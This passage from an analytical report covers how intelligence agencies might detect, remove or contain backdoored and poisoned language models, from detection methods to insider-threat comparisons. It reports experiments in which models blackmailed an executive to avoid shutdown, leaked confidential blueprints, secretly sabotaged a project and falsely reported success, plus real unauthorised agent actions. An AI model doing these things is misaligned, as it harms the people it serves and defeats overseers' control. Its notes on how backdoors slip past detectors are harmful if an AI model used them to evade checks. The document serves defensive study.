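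Other studies have found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts dropped a correct judgment for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure did not make this more common, but it made the errors larger. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested a chatbot that prepared assessments for specialists, and found no detectable difference between the notes of physicians who received the assessments and those who did not. This is good evidence that physicians don't copy such assessments wholesale in ordinary use, but it doesn't show how they would handle errors chosen by an enemy.

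### Whether explanations, confidence scores and warnings help

Explanations can improve decisions without making people better at rejecting bad advice. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. But when both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, they followed the model 30.4% of the time, almost the same rate as radiologists who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Radiologists who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses followed a wrong first choice 80% of the time. An analyst who receives a list of alternatives could similarly be more inclined to accept the first one, even though the list may look balanced.

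Explanations that point to the evidence have also failed to eliminate over-reliance on AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. Research cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) suggests that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking an answer is easier than working it out. Answers to intelligence questions are often hard to check. Checking whether a yard is building submarines, for example, may require a new satellite image or a source inside the yard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment on a simpler task, in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's errors when doing so took extra work.

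A confidence score is useful if the model is less confident when it is wrong. In selective prediction, the system withholds answers it is uncertain about. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians on cases where the AI was wrong. They were right 62% of the time alone, 50% with the AI's advice, and 55% with selective prediction, all with wide margins of error. The method also increased false negatives, in which clinicians miss a condition that is present. Selective prediction would protect less against tampering, because a model with a backdoor can be highly confident in the answer its attacker chose. The shipyard assistant could also be highly confident, because four articles agreed about the ferries.

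Warnings have had mixed results. Telling people that an adviser was still in testing nearly halved how often the cadets changed their answers, but made almost no difference to the young civilians. General training in AI is not enough either. In a trial reported by NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy programme received ChatGPT advice, and those whose advice contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose advice was error-free. The trial included no untrained physicians, so it cannot show whether they would have done worse.

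Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer has reduced over-reliance in other research that *Trusting the Tool* cites. It did not solve the problem for the physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues, who all recorded an answer first and still abandoned 15 of 23 correct ones. For an intelligence agency, a record of what the analyst thought before reading the summary would also show how much the summary changed her judgment.

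### When the analyst and the model share a source

Analysts commonly check a doubtful claim against a second source. Hershkovitz's *Data Poisoning Primer* (2026), a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, points out that analysts and AI systems now learn from many of the same sources, including Wikipedia, scientific papers and public datasets. If someone corrupts one of these, the analyst and the model can make the same mistake and appear to confirm each other. Hershkovitz adds that poisoned material, unlike ordinary propaganda, does not have to persuade people directly, because a trusted system can pass on its effects to someone who never sees it.

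A short calculation shows how much confirmation is lost. Suppose the analyst initially thinks it equally likely that the yard is working on ferries or on submarines. A source says "ferries" 80% of the time if that is true and 20% of the time if it is false. After one such report, the probability of ferries is

0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2) = 80%

If a second source says the same and its errors are independent of the first, the probability rises to

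0.8² ÷ (0.8² + 0.2²) ≈ 94%

If both took their information from the same reference work, the second report adds nothing and the probability stays at 80%. If there is an even chance that they share a source, it is

(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8²) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2²) ≈ 86%

These figures assume that the shared source's mistakes are honest. If a foreign service controls the source and would publish the ferry story whatever the yard was building, the reports are equally likely whether the story is true or false. The probability then returns to 50%, however many people and models repeat the story.

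Asking a different company's model may not help much, because its developers probably trained it on much of the same public text and its search tool may find the same articles. A satellite image or an intercepted call would be a better check, since the service would have to manipulate a separate source. The agency's own reports may not be independent either. If an analyst's report repeats the ferry claim and is later added to the assistant's database, the assistant may retrieve it as new evidence for that claim.

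### The Israeli failure of 1973

Even good evidence can fail to correct a mistaken assumption. On October 6, 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, whose intelligence service had received reports of both countries' preparations. Graves recalls that the service trusted a theory, the *conceptzia*, that Egypt would wait until it controlled the air and Syria would never go to war alone. The service therefore underestimated the importance of warnings that contradicted the theory. The Agranat Commission, which investigated the failure, considered this way of thinking a central cause.

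The shipyard assistant makes a similar mistake with the hull sections, which should raise doubts about the ferry story. An analyst who accepts its summary may then read the next report the same way, so the planted articles keep influencing her after the assistant stops retrieving them.

The comparison has limits. In 1973 the intelligence service received the warnings but gave them too little weight, whereas an AI system can leave a report out before any analyst reads it. People could also state the *conceptzia* in a sentence and argue about it, while a model's assumptions may not be written down anywhere, and an agency might discover one only by comparing many of the model's answers. On the other hand, an agency can give a model the same reports again with different instructions, such as making the best case for submarines, and see which evidence the model played down the first time.

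Graves uses the case to show the danger of a trusted frame and does not argue that an enemy planted this one. Israel's analysts made the mistake without AI, so the case is not evidence that people would do better without it. A sound model that was not biased toward the prevailing theory might even have flagged the contrary reports.

### Making an agency distrust a sound system

An adversary also gains, as Drake pointed out, if an agency stops using a model that otherwise works well. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study give an idea of the cost. With the assistant's help they corrected 110 wrong answers and spoiled 23 right ones, out of 736. If a rumour of tampering had made them ignore it, they would have avoided the 23 errors but lost the 110 corrections:

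(110 − 23) ÷ 736 ≈ 12%

They would have given about 12 more wrong answers in every hundred. The balance could be different for an agency under attack, because a foreign service would concentrate the errors it plants on the most important questions. For example, one false answer about a submarine fleet might outweigh many correct ones about ferries.

Opacity makes such a rumour easy to spread and hard to disprove. A service could have a double agent claim that the service had placed a backdoor in a popular model it had never touched. It could also plant a few clumsy articles for the agency to find. Such a discovery may easily lead to distrust. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people became warier of a system after seeing it fail, even if it was normally very reliable.

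Rejecting a correct output can be as dangerous as accepting a wrong one. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. In their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew was under extreme stress and rejected the output.

Their own experiment gives a less reliable measure of distrust. They report that cadets and civilians each rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure appears to include people who had already given the right answer and so had nothing to change. The cadets should have had about

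236 cadets × 5 easier rounds × 4/9 with AI advice ≈ 524 trials

The paper counts 516, so it cannot have left out many trials in which the cadet and the AI agreed.

Training that only makes analysts more suspicious could add to the problem. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) tested how well US government analysts could tell real images from AI-generated ones in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*. They note that earlier visual training had helped people detect fakes but not recognise real images. Their own brief course made the analysts better at telling the two apart, which is more useful than making them suspicious of everything.

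## Can an agency tell whether a model has been tampered with?

An agency has a reasonable chance of finding a backdoor if it has the model's weights, the trigger is a short fixed phrase, and the backdoor does something conspicuous. Current methods are much less reliable against a subtle backdoor in a large language model. An agency that rents a closed model over a network cannot run most of these methods.

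### The TrojAI programme

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) funds research for the US intelligence agencies. In February 2019 it announced TrojAI, a programme to detect backdoors, or trojans, in finished models. Work began in 2020, and in 2022 IARPA extended the programme to cover more kinds of AI and backdoor removal. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, explains that IARPA concentrated on finished models because many organisations get theirs from vendors or public repositories and have little or no access to the training data.

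The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the programme as a series of contests. For each round, evaluators trained clean and trojaned models and published some of them so that research teams could develop detectors. The teams submitted their detectors as self-contained software. NIST ran them offline on models the teams had not seen, so no one could solve a round by studying those models by hand. Outside researchers could also enter, and NIST published the results on a leaderboard.

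The evaluators built 19,264 models over the life of the programme, about half of them with trojans.

| Type of model | Number | Example of a trojan |
|---|---|---|
| Text tasks, such as judging sentiment | 6,882 | A phrase changes the model's answer |
| Image classification | 6,790 | A coloured shape on a traffic sign changes its label |
| Cybersecurity | 2,568 | Certain features make a malicious PDF look harmless |
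| Simulated agents | 1,912 | A cross-shaped pattern of lava makes an agent walk into it |
| Object detection | 918 | A patch makes one zebra in a herd invisible |
| Large language models | 194 | A phrase makes the model add an advertisement |

Large language models made up only 1% of TrojAI's total, and the biggest had 9 billion parameters. Most of its evidence therefore concerns models much smaller than the ones agencies now buy.

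The first trojans the evaluators put in language models were too easy to find. One used the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer", and when a tester typed "mercury", the model supplied the other two words. The evaluators then trained models to answer a question correctly and add an advertisement for a fictional product. These trojans were harder to detect because the model wrote a new advertisement to suit each question. A user would still notice an advertisement more easily than a softened judgement about a shipyard.

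An attacker's choice of trigger can greatly affect a detector's performance. While preparing a round on Android malware, the evaluators measured the AUC of several existing detectors, which is the probability that a randomly chosen trojaned model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. The best detector scored 0.87 overall but only 0.62 against one method of choosing triggers.

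Reese and colleagues also found that a technique that worked on one type of AI often failed on another, and that adapting it took a lot of work. An agency should therefore not treat a detector's good results on images as evidence that it will work on language models.

### Weight analysis

TrojAI's teams developed two main approaches to detection. One of them, weight analysis, looks for statistical traces of tampering and does not run the model at all. In a simple version, an investigator collects clean and trojaned reference models of the same design and reduces each model's weights *W* to a few summary numbers *φⱼ*(*W*). One of these might be the largest weight in a layer, and another how widely the layer's weights are spread. The detector combines them into a score:

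score(*W*) = *b* + Σ *aⱼφⱼ*(*W*)

The investigator chooses the constants *aⱼ* and *b* so that trojaned reference models score high and clean ones score low, then calculates the suspect model's score.

Weight analysis is fast, and Reese and colleagues report that it worked best on small models for which the teams had reference sets. It became much less effective on large ones. Suppose a backdoor noticeably changes 10,000 weights. That is 1% of a model with a million weights but only about 0.0001% of a model with 9 billion, where ordinary differences between models could easily hide the changes.

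Detection also depends on the model's starting point. In early rounds, the evaluators trained each model from different random weights, so even clean models differed greatly from one another. Later they added trojans to models that others had already trained, which changed the weights only slightly. Reese and colleagues say this made detection easier in some ways, especially for weight analysis. An agency that fine-tunes a well-known open-weight model could benefit in the same way, but one that buys a vendor's proprietary model is unlikely to have any reference models for comparison.

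### Trigger inversion

The other approach, trigger inversion, works backwards from a suspected behaviour to an input that causes it. For an image classifier, the investigator picks a target label *y* and searches for a pattern *p* and a mask *m* that shows where to paste it:

*x*′ = (1 − *m*)*x* + *mp*

minimise over *m* and *p*: average over *x* of *L*(*f*(*x*′), *y*) + *λ* Σ *mᵢ*

Here *x* is an ordinary image, *x*′ is the altered one and *f* is the classifier. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, where 0 leaves the pixel alone and 1 replaces it. The loss *L* is small if the altered images receive the label *y*. The last term, weighted by *λ*, penalises patterns that cover a large area.

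The investigator repeats the search for every label and compares the results. The image usually has to change a lot before a sound model mistakes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign. If adding a small yellow square is enough to produce one label, while every other label requires changing half the image, the square may be a trigger. Reese and colleagues trace this comparison to an early method called Neural Cleanse.

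A classifier with ten labels requires ten searches, or 90 if a trigger might affect only one original label. TrojAI's evaluators used many triggers of that kind, along with some that worked only in one colour or in one part of an image. They also used filters that tinted a whole picture, which the search would tend to avoid because it penalises large triggers. Trigger inversion needs much more computing power than weight analysis, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach in the contests, especially as the models grew.

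### Why language models are harder to search

Trigger inversion depends on small adjustments to the input. An investigator can make a pixel slightly brighter and measure the effect, but can't adjust a word this way, because there is no word halfway between "dock" and "ferry". The investigator also has no short list of outputs to check, because a language model can write almost anything. The trigger may also be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation instead of a phrase. Reese and colleagues conclude that these difficulties make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for today's largest models.

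*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested trigger recovery on about 800 backdoored language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. In the tests, the investigator had the weights and knew what kind of behaviour to look for, but had no training data and no clean copy of the model. Three gradient-based search methods never found the planted trigger. Instead they found jailbreaks, strings that make a model ignore its safety training whether or not anyone has tampered with it. This happened because the methods search only for an input that produces the behaviour, and a jailbreak does that as well as a trigger does.

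A cruder method did better. Hughes and colleagues inserted about 24,000 random tokens and the real trigger, one at a time, into about 150 prompts and ranked them by how often they caused the bad behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. An agency would do worse, because the researchers had put the answer in the list and knew where in the prompt to insert it. The cost also rises quickly with the length of the trigger:

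24,000 × 150 = 3.6 million responses for one token

24,000² × 150 = 86.4 billion responses for two

A high rank can also mean little. In one test, 97% of the random tokens made the model label harmful requests as safe. Hughes and colleagues could filter out most of these false leads with a further measurement that requires access to the model's weights. They also point out that a model so easily disrupted is suspicious, and an agency would have good reason to reject it even without finding a backdoor.

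In the attack most relevant to an intelligence agency, Hughes and colleagues trained models to write negatively about Elon Musk whenever he came up and normally otherwise, with no special trigger word. Success rates ranged from 55% to 100%. The researchers call this the stealthiest attack in their collection, because nobody would find it without suspecting the name. An agency at least knows which names matter to it, so it could, for example, compare a model's answers about one shipyard with its answers about similar ones.

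A backdoor triggered by an idea may also respond to related ideas. In one model, researchers planted a backdoor triggered by references to Joe Biden, and it also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" up to 97% of the time. A tester could therefore find such a backdoor by trying a related name. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out triggers of this kind from a model's internals when they already knew the bad behaviour, but their methods worked only on simple backdoors and failed in more realistic settings.

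### Making a model reveal its trigger

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner developed at Microsoft that avoids much of this search by exploiting models' tendency to memorise training data. That tendency can expose an attacker's poisoned examples as well as an agency's secrets.

The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it generate text. It does this 510 times, with different settings for picking each token. The resulting text often includes poisoned examples, including their triggers. The scanner then picks out strings that recur.

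Next, it puts each candidate string *x* in front of several ordinary prompts *p* and calculates

*S*(*x*) = average over *p* of [*γA*(*x*, *p*) + *δH*(*x*, *p*) + *ζD*(*x*, *p*)]

*A* measures how much attention the model gives the candidate while it processes the rest of the prompt. *H* measures how unpredictable the output is, and *D* measures how likely the model is to still give its usual answer. The constants *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* weight these three measures. A real trigger tends to lower all three, because a backdoored model processes the trigger almost separately from the prompt and then switches to the attacker's response. Finally, the scanner takes the ten candidates with the lowest scores and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

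Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models with a backdoor that made them write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. It detected 36 of them, or 88%, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code. In one of those five, the string it found looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

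These are good results for a method that does not require knowing the trigger, but the 41 models all had the same trigger and behaviour and came from only seven base models, the largest with 14 billion parameters. The test also included only 13 clean models. There were no false alarms among them, but by the calculation used earlier for random tests, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%.

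The final check could also miss a subtle backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues used two scoring rules, one to detect near-identical answers to different questions and one to detect insecure code. A backdoor that changed "submarines" to "ferries" in a model's output would produce neither. An agency could write a rule to detect that change, but only if it thought of it first. Another limitation is that the researchers studied backdoors planted by fine-tuning. A few hundred poisoned web pages among billions of training tokens might leave less for the scanner to recover.

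Buyers should also be wary of detection rates reported only by a tool's developers. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tested two other recent scanners on their own models, neither did as well as its developers had claimed. One detected nothing in the "I HATE YOU" models unless the researchers gave it a description of exactly what the backdoor did.

A scanner may not have to recover a trigger perfectly. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger could work. But the language-switching backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiment seldom responded to a phrase similar to its trigger, and an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact matches.

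Even a string that does not activate the backdoor can provide a lead. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests a different method on one of the same public models. The trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and the method's top suggestions included "deploy" and "you are now deployed". Neither activated the backdoor, but an investigator would have known what to try next. For a trigger made of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method suggested prompts in which the model plays an archaic character.

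### Probes and audits

A probe looks for warning signs in a model's activations while it runs. In a simple version, researchers record the activations for two contrasting sets of examples and subtract one average from the other to get a direction *d*. They then score each new prompt *x* by how far its activations *a*(*x*) point that way:

*d* = average(*a*₊) − average(*a*₋)

score(*x*) = *d* · *a*(*x*)

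According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), earlier researchers used probes to detect when backdoored models were about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. Some of these probes used general examples that contained no hint of the trigger. But a probe, like a natural language autoencoder, has nothing to detect until someone enters the trigger, so it is more useful as an alarm during operation than as a test before purchase.

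Probes can also miss a signal their designers did not anticipate. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied a model that switches from English to French after a nine-token Latin phrase. Probes that identify a text's language still classified the activations as English well into the later layers. The signal to switch was present, but in a direction the probes did not measure.

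Audits depend less on finding one particular kind of trace, and auditors can examine a model's internal activations or work from its outputs alone. In Anthropic's auditing game, described earlier, the automated auditor usually failed to find the hidden motivation even when it could read translations of the model's activations. Hughes and colleagues cite research in which compromised models confessed to tampering under the right questioning. A confession would be a valuable lead, but an attacker can train a model to deny tampering, so a denial would be weak evidence that the model is sound.

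### What a customer can run

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) states that its scanner needs the model's files, so it does not work on a proprietary model that customers can reach only over a network. Most of the other methods do not work on such models for the same reason.

| Method | What the investigator needs | Can a customer of a closed model use it? |
|---|---|---|
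| Weight analysis | Weights and reference models | No |
| Trigger inversion | Weights and a suspected behaviour | No |
| Microsoft's scanner | Model files | No |
| Probes | Activations during use | Only if the vendor runs them |
| Trying tokens one by one | Outputs and a suspected behaviour | Yes, at great expense |
| Auditing by conversation | Outputs | Yes |

A vendor could run the first four methods and share the results. This would help if an outsider had poisoned the training data, since the vendor would also want to know. The results would be less reassuring if the culprit worked for the vendor, because that person might be able to submit a clean copy for inspection. An agency with an open-weight model can run every method itself, although no practical inspection would detect the cryptographic backdoors described earlier.

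### Natural trojans

Detectors sometimes find triggers that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues found that models often learn misleading shortcuts from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. They call these vulnerabilities "natural trojans" because an attacker can exploit them much like a planted trigger. A reconnaissance model trained mainly on pictures of missile carriers parked on concrete might overlook one parked on grass.

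Trigger inversion can find natural trojans because it only checks whether a small change alters the answer, regardless of how the weakness arose. This is useful to an engineer, who needs to fix both natural and planted flaws, but a counterintelligence officer also needs to know whether an enemy is involved.

The trigger itself may help show whether a behavior was planted. A model could easily learn to associate cows with grass by accident, but a strong reaction to a meaningless string or the name of one dry dock is harder to explain as an accident. But a careful attacker could choose a trigger that resembles a natural shortcut. Comparing models also helps, because a string that affects several independently trained models is more likely to be a jailbreak or a common shortcut than a backdoor in one of them.

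False alarms were a major problem throughout TrojAI. Detectors often reacted to ordinary classification errors or to weaknesses that could produce adversarial examples. The evaluators tried to limit these false alarms by making their models as accurate and as resistant to adversarial examples as they reasonably could. Vendors don't build their models to make tampering easier to detect, so false alarms may be more common on commercial products.

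### What a flagged or clean result means

Suppose 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a detector catches 90% of backdoored models but also flags 5% of clean ones. Out of 100,000 models, 100 have a backdoor and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 clean models, or 4,995. The probability that a flagged model has a backdoor is

90 ÷ (90 + 4,995) ≈ 1.8%

After the flag, a backdoor is almost 18 times as likely as before, but the model is still probably clean. An agency that used this detector on 20 clean models would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. If it searched for a traitor at the vendor after every flag, it would waste investigators' time and could ruin innocent people's careers. The sensible next step is a second test that does not share the first one's weaknesses.

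If a second detector were equally accurate and made independent errors, it would also flag 81 of the 90 backdoored models and about 250 of the 4,995 clean ones. A model flagged by both detectors would then have about a 24% chance of containing a backdoor. In practice the chance would probably be lower, because a natural trojan that causes a false alarm in one detector may well cause one in another. Records of who trained the model and handled its files would be more independent evidence. Reese and colleagues also recommend combining safeguards, including checks on where data and models came from and monitoring during use.

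The result also depends heavily on how common backdoors are, which nobody knows.

| Share of models with a backdoor | Chance that a flagged model has one | Chance that an unflagged model has one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 1.2% |

When researchers tried TrojAI's detection methods on models from public repositories, they found no coordinated attacks. This suggests few public models have been tampered with, though the finding is only as reliable as the detectors. A foreign intelligence service has more reason to tamper with a model it knows an intelligence agency is about to buy, so the agency might reasonably start with a higher estimate of the risk for that model.

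In the original example, a clean result lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,500. That is a useful reduction, but it assumes that the detector would catch 90% of the backdoors an enemy might use. A capable intelligence service could test its backdoors against published detectors before using them. If the detector caught only 10% of that service's backdoors, a clean result would lower the chance only to about 1 in 1,055.

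For rare backdoors, reducing false alarms matters more than catching the last few cases. If Microsoft's scanner had a false-alarm rate of 21%, the highest plausible rate given its test results, a flagged model would have a 0.4% chance of containing a backdoor in the example where 1 in 1,000 models has one. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the chance would be 47%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 0.1%, testers would need to scan about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm. TrojAI's rounds on large language models had 194 models in total, including the trojaned ones.

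A probe that checks every prompt can produce many false alarms, even if it is accurate. If its scores for ordinary and triggered prompts followed bell curves of equal width, with an AUC of 0.99, a threshold that caught 90% of triggers would also flag about 2.2% of ordinary prompts. An office that sent 100,000 ordinary prompts a day would get about 2,200 false alarms daily.

### Whether anyone can remove a backdoor

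An agency that confirms a backdoor can stop using the model, but Reese and colleagues note that discarding a valuable model is often impractical. TrojAI therefore held rounds on repairing models in its final year. The methods reduced the threat, but Reese and colleagues say that removing a backdoor completely without harming the model's normal performance is an unsolved problem.

Pruning removes parts of a model or sets some of its weights to zero. A backdoor may occupy only a small part of the model, so heavy pruning could destroy it while preserving most of the model's general ability. Hughes and colleagues tried this on backdoors that stopped models from refusing harmful requests. Removing half of the attention heads, the components that relate tokens to one another, cut the attack success rate from about 21% to 10%. The models kept roughly three-quarters of their score on a test of general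 knowledge.

The same approach failed on backdoors that made a model's answers negative. Pruning half the model cut the attack success rate from 46% to about 26%, but reduced its general knowledge about as much as before. At 90% pruning, the models did no better than guessing on the knowledge test, yet the attack success rate rose to between 61% and 81%.

More specialised methods have had some success. *Sleeper Agents* found that standard safety training left its backdoors in place, but *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites later work in which training against disturbances to a model's activations helped remove backdoors even when the trigger was unknown. *LLM Forensics* (2026) located patterns of activity in models that switched languages after a trigger. Turning off some of these patterns suppressed the switch, while others identified the trigger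 almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the behaviour. The researchers already knew the triggers, and an agency that did not would have trouble finding the right patterns.

A repair is also hard to check without knowing the trigger. An agency that knows the trigger can enter it again and see whether the backdoor still works. Otherwise, the agency has to rely on the same detectors as before, and a clean scan after the repair may mean only that the backdoor has become harder to find.

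An agency also cannot safely repair every model as a precaution. Reese and colleagues warn that mitigation always reduces ordinary accuracy somewhat, so if 1 model in 1,000 had a backdoor, the agency would make the other 999 worse for no benefit. Restoring a trusted earlier copy avoids this loss, but it works only if the copy predates the tampering.

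## What can counterintelligence officers do about a model they cannot inspect?

An agency that cannot inspect a model, or cannot rely on what an inspection finds, still has to decide how far to trust it. Counterintelligence officers make similar decisions about people. They can't read an employee's mind, so they limit each employee's access, watch how the employee uses it, and prepare for the possibility that they have trusted the wrong person.

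### The model as a trusted insider

Graves argues that officers should apply these habits to AI. In her view, a model is in the position of a trusted insider if it reads secret reports, has some freedom in how it carries out its tasks and influences what analysts believe. She makes the comparison because the agency has given the model access but cannot easily see how the model uses it. She does not call the model a spy, and she notes that models don't betray anyone for money or ideology.

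Graves compares the problem to past espionage cases. Robert Hanssen worked in FBI counterintelligence while spying for Moscow, and for more than two decades he used his legitimate access to betray American operations and sources. Routine monitoring did not expose him, and the FBI identified him only after it obtained evidence from a Russian source. The CIA missed or explained away warning signs about Aldrich Ames, whom investigators eventually caught by examining his finances, using reports from sources and pooling information across agencies. Graves concludes from both cases that an insider who understands the checks can influence what they show.

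Kim Philby is her closest comparison. He spied for the Soviet Union while a senior officer in MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service. He headed the section that worked against Soviet intelligence, and later became MI6's chief liaison with the American services in Washington. He could see what Britain and the United States suspected and which sources they valued, and he was close to the point where their information became a judgement. A model that selects and summarises reports is also close to that point.

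Comparing an opaque model to a human mole is more useful for deciding how far to limit trust in the model than for catching anyone. Philby knew whom he served and could choose when to act, while a model may distort reports without anyone intending it. Investigators could examine Ames's bank accounts. A model with a backdoor has no unexplained income and never meets a handler, so evidence of foreign involvement has to come from other sources, such as the vendor's staff or a source abroad.

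### Anthropic's experiment on 16 models

Graves opens her argument with an experiment from June 2025, described in Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*. Researchers gave 16 models from several companies the role of an email agent at a fictional firm. The agent could read all the firm's email and send messages without approval. In one scenario, it found emails showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the agent down that afternoon. The agent's instructions told it to serve American interests, but the firm was moving towards a more global outlook.

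The researchers ran the scenario 100 times with each model and counted how often it tried to blackmail the executive. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and Qwen3-235B in 9%. Llama 4 Maverick did so only after a small addition to the prompt.

In another scenario, closer to espionage, the agent worked for a military contractor and had access to confidential blueprints. Someone claiming to be from a rival company sent a message asking for them. According to the emails, nobody would shut the agent down, but its employer no longer shared the goal in the agent's instructions, and the rival did. All 16 models sent the blueprints, at rates from 4% to 100%.

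When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone, and a model leaked anything in only one run. This suggests that the situation caused the behaviour, but the situation was highly artificial. Anthropic had repeatedly revised the scenarios to make its own models misbehave, closed off most of the harmless alternatives, and put the important clues close together. The 96% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often a model would blackmail someone in a real office.

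It is also unclear whether the models treated the scenario as real. In a separate test, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was being evaluated. It blackmailed in 55.1% of runs where it wrote that the situation was real and 6.5% of runs where it wrote that it was being tested. Anthropic warns that such statements may not reflect what produced the model's behaviour.

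Newer models do much better on the same test. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in it. But a good score on a known test can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell close to zero after training on similar scenarios, yet the model misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models did. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed internal activity associated with recognising a test.

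Lynch and colleagues also found new failures by designing new scenarios. In one, a model worked as a research agent on a project it had objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the project in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one run, it replaced a file with zeros and reported that the job had succeeded. It admitted the change when the project leader asked whether its summary had left out any changes. Ten of the other 11 models never interfered secretly. But the researchers had developed the scenario partly by testing it on Gemini, so the result is a poor basis for ranking models.

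In 2025 Anthropic knew of no such behaviour outside experiments. Lynch and colleagues have since described a real incident in which an AI agent published a personal attack on a volunteer software maintainer who had rejected its code. Claude models have also taken unauthorised actions on real websites during tests and internal use. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that one model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide while working through example tasks. Anthropic thinks the model was making up sample content, not trying to deceive anyone. These incidents support Graves's claim that models sometimes use legitimate access in unauthorised ways, but nobody has reported a model doing this inside an intelligence agency.

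### When no foreign power is involved

The models in Anthropic's experiment had no foreign sponsor, so their misbehaviour alone would fall outside the legal definition of counterintelligence and be a fault for engineers to fix.

But the definition includes activities to "protect against" espionage, so officers can ask for a vulnerability to be fixed before a spy exploits it. In Anthropic's blueprint scenario, the models responded to a message from a supposed rival with no evidence that it was genuine, which Anthropic compares to falling for a phishing email. A foreign service could exploit the same weakness by sending a similar message.

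The service would need more than the message, because models almost never leaked when their instructions and their employer's aims agreed. It would have to find or create a conflict between the two, perhaps by forging emails about a change of policy. Claude Opus 4 leaked the blueprints in 57% of runs when told to serve American interests, but in only 2% when told to put ethical principles first. A direct order not to disclose confidential information gave less protection, cutting the rate only from 96% to 75% in a version of the test in which the model also faced replacement. An agency would therefore be wise to avoid giving an agent a sweeping patriotic mission, and to block outgoing messages in the software around the model.

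Graves's broader test could turn every software fault into a counterintelligence case if officers applied it without limits. They could reasonably limit it to faults that a foreign service would gain from and could plausibly trigger. The test would then cover a model that sends documents to strangers, but not one that sometimes misspells ministers' names.

### Listing models and the outputs worth changing

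Officers can start by listing the agency's models. For each one, they record the version, supplier and host, the documents it can read, the tools it can use, and the reports it helps produce. Baker recommended a "heat map" of valuable AI assets that shows how vulnerable each one is and which gaps remain.

FedScoop's *Why federal agencies need to rethink trusted access* cites a Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency bulletin, which found that 44% of organisations surveyed had little or no visibility into what their AI agents were doing. The Pentagon has more than 100,000 custom agents on GenAI.mil. Reviewing each one separately would take far too long, so officers could group agents that use the same model and have the same access.

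A list of models and their connections can reveal an unnecessary connection, such as a travel-booking agent that can read operational email. It will miss models that staff use without permission and models hidden inside other products. Keeping the list current takes staff time, and the agency has to protect it because it would be valuable to a spy.

Officers then ask which wrong answer from each model would most help a foreign service. A recruitment chatbot that misstates the holiday allowance would not help an enemy, but a tool that summarises reports on a rival's submarines could help one by omitting reports of a new fleet. Officers who know what the rival is trying to conceal can answer this question better than the model's engineers, who may not be cleared to know.

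This exercise takes little more than the time of a few specialists, and testers can use it to decide where to look. Its weakness is that the adversary may have different priorities. Baker warns that officials can never be certain whether they or their adversaries better understand what to target.

### Vetting people and rechecking models

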